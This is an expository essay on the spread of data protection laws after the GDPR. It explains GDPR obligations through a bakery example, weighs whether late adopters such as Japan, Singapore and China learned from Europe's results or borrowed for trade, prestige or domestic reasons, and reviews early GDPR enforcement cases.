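# What late-adopting countries learned from earlier data protection laws

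## What data protection laws require, and how to tell learning from copying

A data protection law sets conditions on collecting and using information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over it. Sweden enacted the first national one in 1973. The best known today is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. Brazil, India, China and dozens of other countries have since passed such laws or rewritten old ones, and many of these laws resemble the GDPR.

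Scholars disagree about the reason. Lawmakers may have watched how the GDPR performed and kept the parts that worked. They may have copied a respected model without checking whether it worked. Or they may have had purposes of their own, such as trade or state control over data, that had little to do with Europe's results. The question also matters for rules on artificial intelligence, which some countries are again adopting years before others.

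### A bakery and its customer list

A French bakery that delivers bread may keep a list of its customers' names, addresses and e-mail addresses. The list is personal data because each entry relates to an identifiable person. The bakery is the controller, or "data fiduciary" in India's law, because it decides why and how to use the list. The European Commission's *Seven steps for businesses* (2018), a guide for firms that handle personal data only as a side activity, gives bakeries as an example.

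The baker first needs a purpose for collecting personal data. If customers gave their e-mail addresses to hear about offers, the baker cannot sell the addresses to another business. For home delivery, the baker needs an address and the name on the buzzer, but does not need to know whether the customer is married. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) sets out these rules as general principles. It also requires the baker, as the data controller, to keep data accurate and secure, delete it once the purpose has passed, and be able to demonstrate compliance.

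Each use of the list then needs a legal basis, and the GDPR accepts six: consent, a contract, a legal duty, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The contract with the customer covers delivering the bread, and a legal duty covers keeping invoices for the tax office. E-mailing special offers will usually need consent, which the customer must give freely and be able to withdraw as easily as she gave it.

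Legitimate interests is the most flexible of the six legal bases. It lets an organisation use data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. The Commission's example is a pizza merchant who uses delivery addresses to advertise a new product, tells customers so, and stops when they object. legalguide.ie's *Basis for Use* has a similar example of a computer shop that writes to past buyers about similar products, which is justified partly because clients can reasonably expect such offers. The outcome depends on how an authority or court weighs the interests. Saliou (2021), in *The European model*, an article for the French regulator's research unit, pointed out that countries with the same wording on legitimate interest can interpret it very differently.

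Some kinds of data have stricter rules. If the baker notes that a customer has coeliac disease, that is health data, and the GDPR prohibits using it unless the customer explicitly consents or another exception applies.

Customers have the right to ask what data the bakery holds about them and to receive a free copy, normally within a month. They can also have mistakes corrected, have data erased in certain cases, and object to marketing. If the bakery relies on consent or a contract to use their data and processes it by computer, they can take the data to another firm in a machine-readable form, a right called portability.

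A business's duties grow with the risk. The bakery must tell people what it does with their data, keep a short record of its uses, put a password on the file or a lock on the cupboard, and sign a proper contract with any company that sends out its mailings. If a thief copies the list and the theft could harm customers, the bakery has 72 hours from discovering it to tell the data protection authority. Unlike the bakery, a firm that tracks people on a large scale must also appoint a data protection officer and assess the effects of its plans beforehand.

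The authority is an independent public body that supervises how the law is applied. It can order a firm to change or suspend what it is doing. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each fine must be proportionate to the case.

Suppose, finally, that the bakery stores its list with a cloud company outside the EU. The data may go there freely if the European Commission has made an adequacy decision, which means it has found that the country protects data well enough. Otherwise the bakery needs safeguards, the simplest being a set of standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Before making an adequacy decision, the Commission examines the country's rule of law, its public bodies' access to personal data, and whether it has a functioning independent authority. The Commission must review the decision at least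 every four years. In effect, these criteria are a list of things to legislate for a foreign government that wants data to flow in from Europe.

Laws elsewhere combine the same parts differently. Sharma, Myers and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* and found, for instance, that California's law focuses on letting people opt out, while the GDPR asks for agreement in advance.

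### From the 1995 Directive to the present count

Most of the baker's obligations predate the GDPR. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data, known as Convention 108. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) built on it. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own laws, and this one already contained the right of access, the right to object to direct marketing, legitimate interests, independent authorities and the rule that data may leave the EU only for countries with adequate protection. It left penalties to each member state. It also required controllers to notify the authority before any automatic processing, though states could grant exemptions.

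The lawmakers of 1995 wrote in the Directive's preamble that this arrangement would leave member states room for manoeuvre and that disparities could follow. In *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR, the European Parliament and Council described differing levels of protection as an obstacle to business across the Union, in nearly the words their predecessors had used about the national laws before the Directive. This time they chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. They also extended the law to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

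Saliou reported that 81 countries already had a general data protection law in 2012, when the Commission had only just proposed the GDPR, and that 32 of 39 regimes outside Europe closely resembled the Directive. A clause that looks copied from the GDPR may therefore come from the Directive, or from a national law that followed it.

The figure of 32 comes from Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has surveyed data protection laws for more than a decade. In *Now 157 Countries* (2022), he counted 145 countries with such laws at the start of 2021 and 157 by March 2022, and judged that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of the twelve new laws. His *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025) puts the total at 172 by 15 March 2025. An average of 5.4 countries a year have adopted such laws since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since 1973.

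The latest count is higher. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions, covering about 80% of the world's population, and drafts in eight more. There are far fewer than 240 sovereign states, so the directory must include territories, and its count is not directly comparable with Greenleaf's. IAPP's figure for January 2025 was 144 countries, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, while Greenleaf counted 172 two months later. That gap reflects different ways of counting, not 28 new laws. Sources can also differ on a single country. Simpson listed Bangladesh among the countries still considering a draft, but its interim government had issued an ordinance on 9 October 2025 and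 brought most of it into force immediately, according to Greenleaf and Al Razi's *Bangladesh's unconventional data privacy Ordinance*.

For questions about learning from the GDPR, a late adopter is a country that passed its first general data protection law, or rewrote an old one, after April 2016. Rewritten laws have to count because Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws in countries that had none.

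### Four ways a clause can travel

In political science, policy diffusion means that one government's choices depend systematically on earlier choices by other governments. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, treats this definition, from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, as the consensus. Gilardi (2016) cautioned that diffusion is a process, so the fact that two countries' policies have become more alike is only a reason to start looking for it. This caution applies with some force to data protection. Researchers usually look for four mechanisms of diffusion.

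Learning means changing a policy because of evidence about its results elsewhere. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) described it as earlier adopters' successes or failures shaping a later decision. In data protection, learning draws on enforcement evidence, meaning information on how a law worked once applied: cases, fines, delays, compliance, costs, and effects on people and firms. A country that learns from this evidence may adopt a clause, change it or reject it.

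Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar countries have it, regardless of its results. The adopter gains legitimacy or assumes that a modern state has such a policy. Copying means reusing another law's text, whatever the motive. A government can copy a clause word for word because it has studied the clause's results and liked them.

Under competition, a government acts to win or keep business that might go to a rival. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), another review, traces the idea to theorists who expect countries to attract investment by lowering the cost of doing business. Competition can also lead countries to adopt stricter data protection rules, since a country whose firms process European customers' data may gain from matching European law.

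Coercion covers threatened sanctions and promised aid from powerful states or international institutions, and it can also work through treaties. Saliou noted that the EU included the establishment of national data protection frameworks in its 2008 economic partnership agreement with a group of Caribbean states. Adequacy decisions are harder to classify because they can involve both coercion and competition. The EU sets the condition, but a government may pursue the decision because it fears losing contracts to a neighbour that has one. The wider pull of the European market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, also has elements of both.

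The text of a law alone can reveal little about why a country adopted it. If a country added the 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches from the bakery's case, the clause would be identical under several explanations. Its officials may have read European breach reports and concluded that a short deadline gets warnings to customers before thieves can use the data, which would be learning. They may have taken the number from the GDPR because they thought serious privacy laws have that number. The government may have wanted to assure foreign clients that its outsourcing firms already work to European rules, while a rival country's firms do not. Or a trading partner may have made a matching law a condition of an agreement.

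A government can also have several of these motives at once. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* examined three kinds of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of all four mechanisms, with imitation fading sooner than the others. Statistics can separate such effects when there are hundreds of cities and three policies to compare. Data protection involves far fewer governments, most of them with one law and perhaps one revision, so researchers have to rely more on the drafting history.

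Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, criticised these categories as a "patchy set of mechanisms" and proposed a typology instead. Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, added a fifth mechanism, socialisation, in which sustained contact with EU institutions leads officials to take on EU norms. She found that socialisation was the main mechanism in Japan and competition the main one in Singapore. Such contact can give officials evidence about results or only a sense of the EU's prestige, so whether it counts as learning depends on what they heard.

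### Four tests for learning

The first question is whether the evidence existed when the drafters settled the clause's final wording, which may have been long before the law was signed. The GDPR's breach deadline took effect in May 2018, so nobody had a full year of reports under it before the middle of 2019. A country that settled its own 72-hour clause in early 2018 cannot have learned from those reports, even if its ministers later claimed it had. Dates rule out learning only from a particular body of evidence. The same drafters could have studied two decades of practice under the Directive, or California, which had required firms to tell people about breaches since 2003. Where the dates do allow learning, they show only that the drafters had the opportunity.

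One test of learning is whether the drafting records, such as committee reports, consultation papers, explanatory notes and debates, cite evidence about the results of earlier laws. Zhang counted explicit references to foreign models, and comparative studies that a government had sponsored, as signs of learning. Those are sensible places to look, but they are not enough to show learning in the strict sense. A committee can reproduce the GDPR's breach rule in full and recommend it without discussing whether the rule helped anyone.

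Officials may have studied other countries' experience even if they don't cite it, because they also phone colleagues abroad and commission advice that never becomes public. According to Saliou, the association of French-speaking data protection authorities revised Madagascar's draft law and exchanged information with its justice ministry. Such exchanges may not appear in parliamentary records. Conversely, a study in the records may not have informed the decision, since ministers sometimes order studies to support decisions they have already made.

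Another test is fit, meaning whether the change addresses the problem that the evidence showed. Suppose that European authorities had reported a flood of trivial notifications from firms afraid of missing the deadline. Exempting minor breaches would respond to that problem, but extending the deadline from 72 hours to 96 probably would not. Fit is better evidence of learning than adaptation in general, which scholars sometimes read as a sign of reflection. Tunisia modelled its law on the French one but exempted public bodies from its duties on data processing, and an exemption like that can serve the state without fixing any known defect in the original. The test can miss learning, though, because a government may study the evidence and keep a clause unchanged, or read good evidence and still choose a poor remedy.

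The last question, whether the country would have made the change anyway for another reason, is the hardest to answer. Older drafts help most. If a draft that predates the European reports already contained an exemption for minor breaches, the reports did not cause it. Records of what ministries and industry groups wanted before the evidence came out also help. Japan updated its framework with a view to an adequacy decision, so any Japanese change that the Commission wanted could easily be explained by that aim, however good the evidence for the change. But nobody can know for certain what a government would have drafted without the evidence, and having another reason does not rule out learning. A government may want lighter rules for its own firms and also have seen that heavier ones achieved little elsewhere.

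The EU's revision of its own law illustrates how the tests work together, though the evidence came from inside the same jurisdiction. The GDPR dropped the Directive's general duty to notify the authority before processing data, and the baker now keeps a short record to show on request. Lawmakers had time to learn from the old rule, since member states had run notification schemes for well over a decade. They cited that experience explicitly, writing in the preamble that the duty had brought administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection. The remedy fits the problem because it spares low-risk firms the paperwork and puts the effort into assessing risky uses. Lawmakers may still have had other reasons for the change. Companies would have welcomed less paperwork whatever the evidence showed, and a preamble is the lawmakers' own account of their motives.

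## Three explanations of why later laws look as they do

Governments may have followed Europe to gain access to its market or some of its standing. They may instead have chosen provisions based on how European law had worked. Or domestic politics may have determined what the laws do, with drafters borrowing GDPR text for convenience. Each explanation has able defenders and leads to different expectations about what drafting records will contain and which provisions will differ from Europe's.

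### Access to Europe's market, or a share of its standing

In Anu Bradford's account, a firm that sells in many countries can either run a separate version of its service for each or apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019), a law review article that partly disputes her, sets out the conditions under which she expects firms to choose the second option. The regulating power needs a large consumer market, the expertise to write and enforce rules, and a willingness to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the firm must find it impossible or uneconomic to divide its operations by country. An employer can easily keep different working hours in different places, but data are harder to separate. In Bradford's example, Google could not isolate its European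 data collection, so it had to adjust its worldwide operations to the most demanding standard.

So far no foreign parliament has legislated, which is why Bradford calls this a de facto effect. Legislation may follow, because exporters that have already paid to meet European rules have a reason to lobby their own governments for the same rules, which their local competitors would then have to pay to meet too. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (Li and Chen, 2024) summarises three reasons Bradford gave in a later book for governments to adopt GDPR-like laws: they want data to flow freely from the EU, their international companies already comply, and the GDPR has a reputation as a gold standard. That reputation could attract a country with hardly any European trade. The name "Brussels effect" therefore covers both a commercial motive and plain emulation, and evidence for one does not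 establish the other.

The harshest version of the market argument comes from ITIF, a US think tank that favours light regulation of technology. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, which it published in January 2026, calls the process "a form of coercion" and "regulatory imperialism". ITIF argues that the EU has three sources of leverage: the GDPR binds foreign firms directly if they handle Europeans' data, the Commission alone decides which countries' data protection is adequate, and many poorer countries depend on European trade and investment. For example, the EU accounts for 40% of South Africa's e-commerce trade and funds digital projects in Kenya.

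Adequacy is worth having, and one study that ITIF cites linked it to an increase in digital trade of up to 14%. Yet of the 16 decisions ITIF counted in operation, only Argentina's and Uruguay's covered countries in the Global South (Brazil now has one as well). The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later presented it as a model, but gave Kenya no adequacy decision. ITIF complains that such countries bear the expense of a European-style law without getting the access that was supposed to justify it.

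This argument is persuasive about incentives but less so about compulsion and cost. Adequacy is a convenience, since firms in countries without it can still receive European data under standard contract clauses, though ITIF is right that these are laborious for firms with complicated transfers. Some of ITIF's cost figures also measure something other than the GDPR's effect. It reports that data restrictions cut gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR applied only for the last seven months of that period. If adequacy is so seldom granted, a government legislating in the 2020s could also see that from the Commission's own list, and would have less reason to copy the GDPR to get it. Continued copying would then need another explanation, perhaps prestige.

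Schwartz accepts that adequacy gives the EU leverage but disputes that the EU acts unilaterally, and his main evidence is Japan. In 2014 Greenleaf had described Japanese privacy law as a set of "ritual observances" that produced few results. Japan amended the law in 2015, widening individual rights, strengthening its new authority and adding its own limits on sending data abroad. Talks with the Commission opened in January 2017 and ended two years later in an adequacy decision.

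To close the remaining gaps, Japan's authority issued Supplementary Rules, several of which protect only data that arrive from the EU. For example, information about a person's sexual orientation or trade-union membership gained special protection if it came from the EU, but not if it was collected in Japan about a Japanese customer. The Japanese government also made written commitments about how police and security agencies use personal data. In return, Japan obtained the first mutual adequacy decision, and the two sides concluded a large trade agreement alongside it. Schwartz found no sign that Japanese exporters had first adapted to European rules and then lobbied for them, which is the sequence Bradford describes.

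Schwartz's American case supports the same conclusion. The Safe Harbor agreement let US companies volunteer to follow European privacy principles without any general American law. The US negotiator, David Aaron, proposed the idea in 1998, before American firms had much exposure to European-style rules. The EU's flexibility had limits, however, because Commission officials can't guarantee that the EU's Court of Justice will uphold the agreements they negotiate. The court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2020, a year after Schwartz had presented the Privacy Shield as a success.

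Schwartz's other argument explains why a country under little European pressure might still pick the European model. The EU has a single general law for business and government, whereas American privacy law consists of separate statutes for credit reporting, video rentals, banks and so on. A small ministry can adapt one text but would struggle to adapt the American collection. Schwartz's most recent example is Brazil, whose 2018 law shares the GDPR's name and much of its structure. He adds that European ideas have done well in a "marketplace of regulatory ideas" from which the EU also borrows. The GDPR took breach notification from California, parental consent from a US law on children's privacy, and privacy by design (building protection into a product from the start) from Ontario.

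However, a country can adopt a law because it is convenient or because its principles are appealing, without having learned from its results. Schwartz says that Japan judged the merits of competing systems, but his support is mostly a parallel with 1896, when Japan took up Germany's civil code after considering others. He does not point to any Japanese assessment of how well European enforcement worked, though Japan may well have made one.

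If governments legislated for market access, their drafting records should often mention adequacy, foreign clients and trade talks, and exporters should have pressed for the bill. The provisions they bring closer to European law should be those the Commission examines: an independent authority, limits on passing data to third countries, and limits on the state's own access. Rules that cover only European data, like Japan's, are strong evidence of this motive, since a government convinced that a protection works would presumably want it for its own citizens. A government seeking standing should copy less selectively, including clauses with little local use, and its ministers should talk of best practice. Neither motive requires knowing how the GDPR turned out, because a government could act on either using only the text, which the EU published in 2016.

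### Watching before choosing

According to the second-mover argument, countries that legislate later can avoid the mistakes of those that went first. The first country to regulate has to guess what will work, and its firms, courts and officials bear the consequences when it guesses wrong. Companies may buy compliance systems that protect nobody, and judges may spend years working out what a vague phrase means. A country that legislates five years later needs only a few analysts to read the judgments and cost studies. It can then keep what worked and leave out the rest while drafting, when changes cost far less than they would after thousands of firms have reorganised themselves around the law.

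Burman (2019), in *Will a GDPR-Style Data Protection Law Work For India?*, came close to this argument a year after the GDPR began to apply. Writing for Carnegie India, a policy research centre, he urged emerging economies to evaluate the direct and indirect costs of such laws carefully. *Privacy, Power, and the Architecture of Trust*, an Outlook Business opinion column on India's Act, was written after seven years of European practice. According to the column, compliance costs had proved largely fixed, so small firms struggled while large ones absorbed them and extended their lead, and the vagueness of "legitimate interest" had led to litigation. The columnist concluded that strong privacy rights are sound but that an elegant legal text may still be hard to put into practice.

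In *Data Protection Regulation in the Global South*, Bhatt and Burman (2024) drew on discussions at a technology summit in New Delhi to recommend that developing countries take a distinct approach. They wrote that many people in these countries know little about privacy and see regulators as arms of the government, and that regulators have small budgets for policing companies that may be abroad. They proposed mixing heavy penalties with light-touch rules, aligning the laws of neighbouring countries, and writing some legal requirements into software, as advocates of India's public digital systems suggest. They also wanted academics and trade associations to spread information about the benefits and costs of data privacy, which later lawmakers could learn from.

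None of this is advice to wait, and most of it does not depend on European results. Bhatt and Burman argue from differences in circumstances, so a government could accept every recommendation without studying GDPR cases. They praise Brazil for leaving twelve months between its law taking effect and the start of enforcement, so that people could get used to it, but the EU had already allowed two years between adopting the GDPR and applying it. A late adopter with a grace period may just be following European practice.

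These authors say what later adopters ought to do, which does not show that any did it. Their argument also holds only if evidence exists by the time drafters need it and carries over from a rich bloc with long-established regulators to a country that may be setting up its first regulator. Waiting must also do little harm, but people go without protection in the meantime. India's lawmakers deliberated for more than five years, by Bhatt and Burman's count.

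Zhang's study of Japan and Singapore is more useful here because it tries to sort actual decisions by mechanism. She compared both countries' rules with 28 elements of European data protection law, such as purpose limitation, breach notification and an independent authority, and recorded when each country first adopted each one.

| | Early 2000s | First half of the 2010s | By 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
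| Japan | 3 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Singapore | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Japan's twelve came mainly from the 2015 amendments. The EU had not yet adopted the GDPR, so Japan could not have been learning from its enforcement, and Zhang warns against reading the reform as a response to the GDPR. She sees some learning in the earlier period, because officials drafting Japan's 2003 law referred explicitly to Convention 108 and the 1995 Directive. She attributes the larger wave to long contact with European officials and experts. On the Japanese side, Masao Horibe sat on the expert group that drafted the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and later chaired Japan's data protection authority.

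In Singapore, a government advisory committee noted in 2002 that the country's e-commerce code had overlooked the Directive's rules on sending data abroad. It feared this omission could put Singaporean businesses at a disadvantage, and Hong Kong, a close rival, had passed a privacy ordinance in 1996. Zhang reasonably classes this as competition. But she counts the committee's review of several countries' regimes among the signs of competition, while for Japan she counts references to foreign models as a sign of learning. The committee was probably both learning and competing, since it had looked at foreign law and worked out what would happen to trade if Singapore ignored it. Her evidence doesn't show officials in either country asking whether the Directive had protected anyone.

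Other researchers who sort by mechanism find different mixes. In a master's thesis on Southeast Asia, Gomes found competition and learning more prominent than emulation and socialisation. Much depends on how a researcher defines learning, since a broad definition covers almost any case in which officials read foreign statutes.

Singapore's latest revision is a better place to look for the strict kind of learning. Its 2020 amendments require firms to report a data breach within three calendar days, and Zhang records that this matches the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. European authorities had about two years of breach reports by then, so Singapore could have learned from them. But we would expect the same match if Singapore had copied the number without checking how well it worked.

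If lawmakers did learn, their records should cite judgments, cost studies or breach statistics, and they should have changed the clauses that had caused trouble, such as those on legitimate interests or paperwork for small firms. Governments with very different politics that studied the same evidence should also have revised at least some of the same clauses in the same direction, which would be odd if each were only serving its own interests.

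### European wording for domestic purposes

China is the hardest case for the market explanation. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has much of the GDPR's structure and many of its concepts, but Li and Chen point out that China sells few digital services to the EU. They also note that neither side has seriously discussed an adequacy decision, which would be unrealistic anyway given the scale of Chinese state surveillance. Foreign companies are unlikely to have lobbied for European rules, since Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market. Admiration does not explain the resemblance much better, because the Chinese government insists on its sovereignty over the internet.

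Li and Chen explain this by analogy with a gravity assist, in which a spacecraft passes close to a planet, uses its pull to gain speed or change direction, and then continues to its own destination. In their theory, a country moves its law closer to a powerful foreign model to get past obstacles at home, and the resemblance between the two laws may be temporary. They set out three hypotheses.

A country's law depends on several "sources of gravity", most of them domestic. From 1988 to 2009, Chinese civil law protected privacy only where someone could show damage to their reputation. Legislators then tried a tort law, criminal penalties for selling personal information, consumer law and, in 2016, a cybersecurity law. Meanwhile, scholars wrote complete draft bills, some commissioned by state bodies. A draft led by Zhou Hanhua, commissioned in 2005, resembled the EU's Directive in its principles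 and individual rights but had separate rules for public bodies. Another draft, in 2017, followed the GDPR more closely. European concepts reached Chinese lawmakers partly through these scholars, years before the official public consultation.

The next hypothesis, "strategic acceleration", is that countries borrow because it saves time and lends legitimacy. The clearest sign of borrowing is the clause in China's law that applies it to foreign companies serving or analysing people inside the country. European legislators first proposed such wording in 2012. Li and Chen found nothing like it in Chinese legislation before the 2020 draft, which makes coincidence unlikely. The Chinese law also has close counterparts to the GDPR's rules on withdrawing consent, data portability and impact assessments.

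The third explanation, "asteroid capture", is that domestic goals eventually pull the law into their own orbit, as a planet captures an asteroid. For China the goal is cyber sovereignty, meaning state control over the country's networks and data for security. China's law departs from the GDPR where this goal would lead one to expect. The GDPR requires an independent authority, but China gave the main role to the Cyberspace Administration, which is also an office of the Communist Party, and shared the rest among other ministries. Sending data abroad normally requires a procedure that the Cyberspace Administration runs or defines, as well as the individual's consent, whereas under the GDPR explicit consent can sometimes be enough. Any administrative regulation can create an exception to the rule on deleting old data.

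The theory fits the Chinese text well, but there are two reasons for caution. Access to China's legislative records is restricted, as Li and Chen acknowledge, so they have to infer much of the motive from the wording and sequence of the drafts. The theory can also explain opposite outcomes. When China relaxed its data export rules in March 2024, they read the change as another instance of selective alignment, serving economic recovery and diplomacy. If both tighter and looser rules support the theory, it needs some outcome that would count against it, perhaps a regulator independent of the party or a serious Chinese bid for adequacy.

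Li and Chen also concede a good deal to Bradford, since they think the EU model prevailed over alternatives such as the American consumer approach mainly because of its ideas and technical maturity. They disagree with her about whether the EU was using the countries that adopted its model or those countries were using the EU.

Corning (2024) gives a quite different domestic explanation in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, a study of the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The paper separates two parts of lawmaking. The GDPR's influence is easy to see in "scripting", the drafting of the text. But Corning argues that "problematisation", the process by which a society comes to regard something as a problem that needs a law, happened at home. As more of daily life moved online, threats to data security grew, and people in these countries learned from them that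 they needed better protection.

Corning calls this domestic learning, and the name is fair, but the country is learning from its own troubles rather than from Europe's results. Domestic learning can explain why and when a country wanted a law, but not why the law has a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches. Because a law can have a local cause and a foreign template, someone who looks only at the text will overestimate the EU's influence, and someone who looks only at the events before the bill will underestimate it.

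Domestic politics also helps explain how laws can combine European wording with wide state powers. A government can copy the GDPR's principles almost word for word, then widen the exceptions or leave them to regulations it writes later. *From fragmentation to interoperability*, a comparison of four Southeast Asian countries' laws, describes this as "selective transplantation", in which states adopt core GDPR principles but keep their own priorities, such as Vietnam's emphasis on security. In 2020, Burman objected that India's bill at the time increased the state's surveillance power without adequate checks. Bradford herself warned, before China passed its law, that a Brussels effect "on paper" might not put European principles into practice there.

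If domestic politics decided what a later law says, its unusual clauses should have precedents in older local statutes, earlier drafts or the known wishes of a ministry. The law should differ from foreign models mainly on state access to data, control of the regulator and storage of data at home, and the parts it borrows should be those that constrain the government little. The bill should speed up more after a local scandal or a change of government than after news from Europe.

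### Where the explanations part

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If a law was drafted before the GDPR took effect, its drafters cannot have learned from the GDPR in force, but no date can rule out the influence of market access, prestige or domestic politics. China's official draft appeared in 2020, when evidence from Europe was available, yet Li and Chen explain the draft without referring to that evidence.

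Drafters' citations are more revealing if one distinguishes between kinds of citation. A comparative table of foreign statutes is compatible with every explanation, as Singapore's working papers show. A reference to the adequacy criteria points to trade, and a reference to a local data leak points to Corning's domestic learning. Only a reference to what happened after a foreign law took effect points to learning from abroad.

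A law's provisions are most useful for telling the explanations apart when the explanations predict opposite things, as they do for government exemptions. The Commission examines public bodies' access to data, so a country that wants adequacy has a reason to keep these exemptions narrow, as Japan did with its written commitments, while a government that mainly wants control has a reason to make them broad. Lighter duties for small firms are less helpful because they might reflect studies of European compliance costs or a small-business lobby that would have asked for them anyway.

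How the laws work in practice matters too, because two countries can enact the same text and apply it differently. If the motive is commercial, as Bradford argues, we should expect some real enforcement, at least of the parts that Europe watches. The Commission undertook to review its adequacy decision on Japan within two years and every four years after that, with particular attention to the Supplementary Rules, so the Japanese regulator would put the data flows at risk if it let those rules lapse. If a country learned from Europe's experience, it should run into fewer of the same difficulties. Li and Chen expect China to enforce its law for different ends. When they wrote in 2024, they could find only one major fine, about $1.2 billion against the ride-hailing company Didi, and the authorities had based it only partly on the new law.

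## What Europe's enforcement record showed, and when

No one could study the GDPR's results until authorities and courts began applying it, and at first they moved slowly. *The GDPR at five*, Swift's May 2023 review for the news agency MLex, gives the number and value of fines for each year.

| Year | Fines | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, from May | 13 | €0.56 million |
| 2019 | 172 | €60 million |
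| 2020 | 455 | €172 million |
| 2021 | 544 | €1.08 billion |
| 2022 | 697 | €1.26 billion |
| 2023, to May | 176 | €1.23 billion |

A few cases account for most of the total value of fines. One fine on Google makes up about five-sixths of the 2019 total, one on Amazon more than two-thirds of the 2021 total, and one on Meta nearly all of the 2023 total. At the end of 2020, a foreign official would have seen a law that allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover and had led to about €233 million in fines across the EU.

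### The first large fine

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, a campaign group complained about Google to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. A second group complained on 28 May. On 21 January 2019 the CNIL fined Google €50 million, which the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) described as the first significant GDPR sanction by any authority against a major global internet company.

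The CNIL explained the fine in a statement, *The CNIL's restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), which was republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national authorities. Someone setting up an Android phone sometimes needed five or six steps to find out what Google did with their data. Personalised adverts were on by default, and the setting was behind a button marked "More options". To create an account, the user had to agree to everything at once, from advertising to speech recognition. The CNIL held that consent under the GDPR requires a clear act by the user and a separate choice for each purpose.

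This CNIL document was probably the most useful one from the GDPR's first year for people drafting laws outside the EU. The GDPR already required consent to be specific and unambiguous, but the CNIL showed which ordinary sign-up screens failed that test.

The case also went quickly because the CNIL could proceed alone. On 1 June 2018 it sent the complaints to its European counterparts to find out whether it was the right authority to handle them. Google's European headquarters were in Ireland, so the case would normally have gone to the Irish regulator. But the authorities concluded that Google's Irish office did not then make the decisions about data from Android accounts, so no single authority had priority. The CNIL finished less than eight months after the first complaint.

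### How a cross-border case reaches a decision

Most complaints about large platforms take a longer route. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, the lead authority is the one in the EU country where the company has its main establishment. If a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about a social network that runs its European business from Dublin, Austria passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

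Ireland investigates and writes a draft decision, which it sends to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to raise reasoned objections. Ireland must either accept the objections and revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB, which issues a binding decision on the disputed points. Ireland then has a month to adopt a final decision, which the company can challenge in the Irish courts.

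This arrangement spares companies from answering to every national regulator separately, and it stops two countries from reaching opposite conclusions about the same service. Its weakness is that the GDPR sets deadlines for the steps after the draft decision but none for the investigation before it.

Twitter was the first big technology company whose case went through the whole procedure. A software bug had made some users' protected posts public when they changed their e-mail address, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. The *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission covered only whether Twitter had reported the breach within 72 hours and kept a proper record of it, not the bug itself.

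| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Twitter reports the breach | 8 January 2019 |
| Ireland opens its inquiry | 22 January 2019 |
| Ireland sends its draft decision to the other authorities | 22 May 2020 |
| The EDPB begins to settle the dispute | 8 September 2020 |
| The EDPB adopts its binding decision | 9 November 2020 |
| Ireland issues its final decision | 9 December 2020 |

Ireland's investigation took sixteen months, and the dispute with other authorities took another six and a half. Ireland had proposed a fine of between €135,000 and €275,000. Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm, reported that the Austrian, German and Italian authorities had called this too small to deter anyone. The EDPB rejected several other objections but told Ireland to raise the amount, and the final fine was €450,000. France, working alone, had needed less than eight months to fine Google more than a hundred times as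 much. Two cases are weak evidence, since France and Ireland were examining different breaches. But Ireland's case was much narrower, so complexity is unlikely to explain the delay.

### Why cases piled up in Ireland

Ireland is the European base of Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Google and several other platforms, so one authority in a small country became the lead for a large share of the most contested cases. Observers disagreed about how well it handled them.

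In July 2021 the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Justice, a cross-party group of 14 politicians, reported on the problem after a public hearing. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, the committee wanted the Data Protection Commission to move urgently from guidance to enforcement, make more use of its power to order companies to stop processing data, and publish the steps it follows with complaints. It also asked for two more commissioners, a separate decision-making unit and a staffing review. The committee thus blamed priorities, procedure and resources as well as the number of cases. Ireland later moved from one commissioner to several.

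Other authorities had also lost patience with Ireland. The ICCL's *Today's Twitter decision exposes a dismal view* (2020), a press release from an Irish civil liberties group, listed seven national authorities that had objected to parts of the Twitter draft. In later disputes the EDPB repeatedly pushed Irish fines up. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but the EDPB's decision led to a €1.2 billion fine in May 2023. Ireland's position at the top of the enforcement tables is therefore due in large part to pressure from other European regulators.

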